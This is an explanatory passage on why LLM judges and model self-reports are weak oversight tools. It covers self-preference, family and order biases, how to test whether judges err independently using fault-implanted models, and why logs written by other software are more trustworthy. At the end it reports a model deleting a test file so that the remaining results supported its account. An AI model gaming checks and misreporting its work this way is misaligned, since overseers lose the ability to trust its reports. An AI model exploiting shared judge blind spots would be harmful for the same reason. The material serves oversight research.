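An LLM judge can also share mistakes with the model it is judging. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising American doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who had written them. To keep the quality of the answers out of the comparison, the team looked at how different judges ranked the same answer:

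self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. Telling the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced this effect, so it does not depend on knowing the author.

A simple explanation is that a model uses the same information to write an answer and to judge it. If that information includes the false claim that a drug is safe in pregnancy, the model will recommend the drug and then give high marks to answers that do the same. Those marks repeat the original mistake, so they don't confirm that the answer is right.

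Judges also tend to favour models related to them. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four families of open models, with no judge rating its own answers. Qwen's answers were the best and other judges liked them too, so a crude comparison of the Qwen judge's preference for Qwen's answers over other families' answers exaggerated its bias. The study therefore compared the Qwen judge's support for Qwen's answers (62.0%) with the other judges' support for them (54.4%), a difference of 7.6 percentage points. The other families' judges also favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

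Familiarity may explain much of this. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, word for word, as text from other families. When the team controlled for predictability, the link between family and preference shrank by 61%, though they do not claim this proves the cause. Family preference is not universal. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own family than other judges were.

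The order of the answers mattered even more in Awuni's study. Swapping the two answers changed the judges' choice of winner for 55.4% of the pairs. Anyone who uses LLM judges to compare answers should therefore present each pair in both orders.

Asking a model about its own work in the same conversation adds another bias. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten leading models on tasks such as writing code and operating a computer. The models often rated an action more favourably when the conversation presented it as their own, especially if they had just produced it. The bias was much weaker or absent for actions by people or other models. A fresh conversation should therefore remove only some of the bias, because the models in Ansari's study favoured their own answers even when they were not told which were theirs.

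These results may help explain why self-reports of responsiveness in Contreras's personality study correlated at 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. The judges came from other developers, but this may not have made them independent of the models they rated.

### Making a second source more independent

A second model is more useful if it has different evidence. It should read the first model's actions, not just its summary, in a new conversation and preferably before it sees the first model's explanation. Rewording the second model's instructions is a poor substitute, because in Hossain's main test, model judges prompted in different styles shared as many errors as those prompted in the same style.

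The best way to check whether two judges err independently is to test them on cases with known answers, and Hossain and colleagues suggest that about 100 may be enough. An investigator could use models with implanted faults, like those in AuditBench, and count how often both judges miss the same fault. If each judge misses 20 of 100 faults and about four of these are the same, their errors on these faults are close to independent. If 12 are the same, the correlation between their errors is about 0.5. The test cases need to resemble the real ones, because judges whose errors are independent on flattery may still both miss a fault that neither has learned to recognise.

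People are likely to make different mistakes from models, but only if they read the transcripts themselves. A reviewer should therefore read a sample, including some transcripts that an LLM judge passed, before seeing the judge's verdicts. Kraemer's method also suggests including people who use the model for ordinary work, since staff who read test transcripts all see the model in the same setting.

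The main question about a log is who or what wrote each part. The model writes its own messages and visible reasoning, so these parts are still self-report, though they can reveal a good deal. Other software produces the test results, the list of changed files and the record of network connections. These are more independent, as long as the model cannot edit them.

The log also has to cover the right events. When Claude Mythos Preview deleted the test file, the results of the remaining tests would have supported the model's account, but a record of file changes would have shown the deletion.
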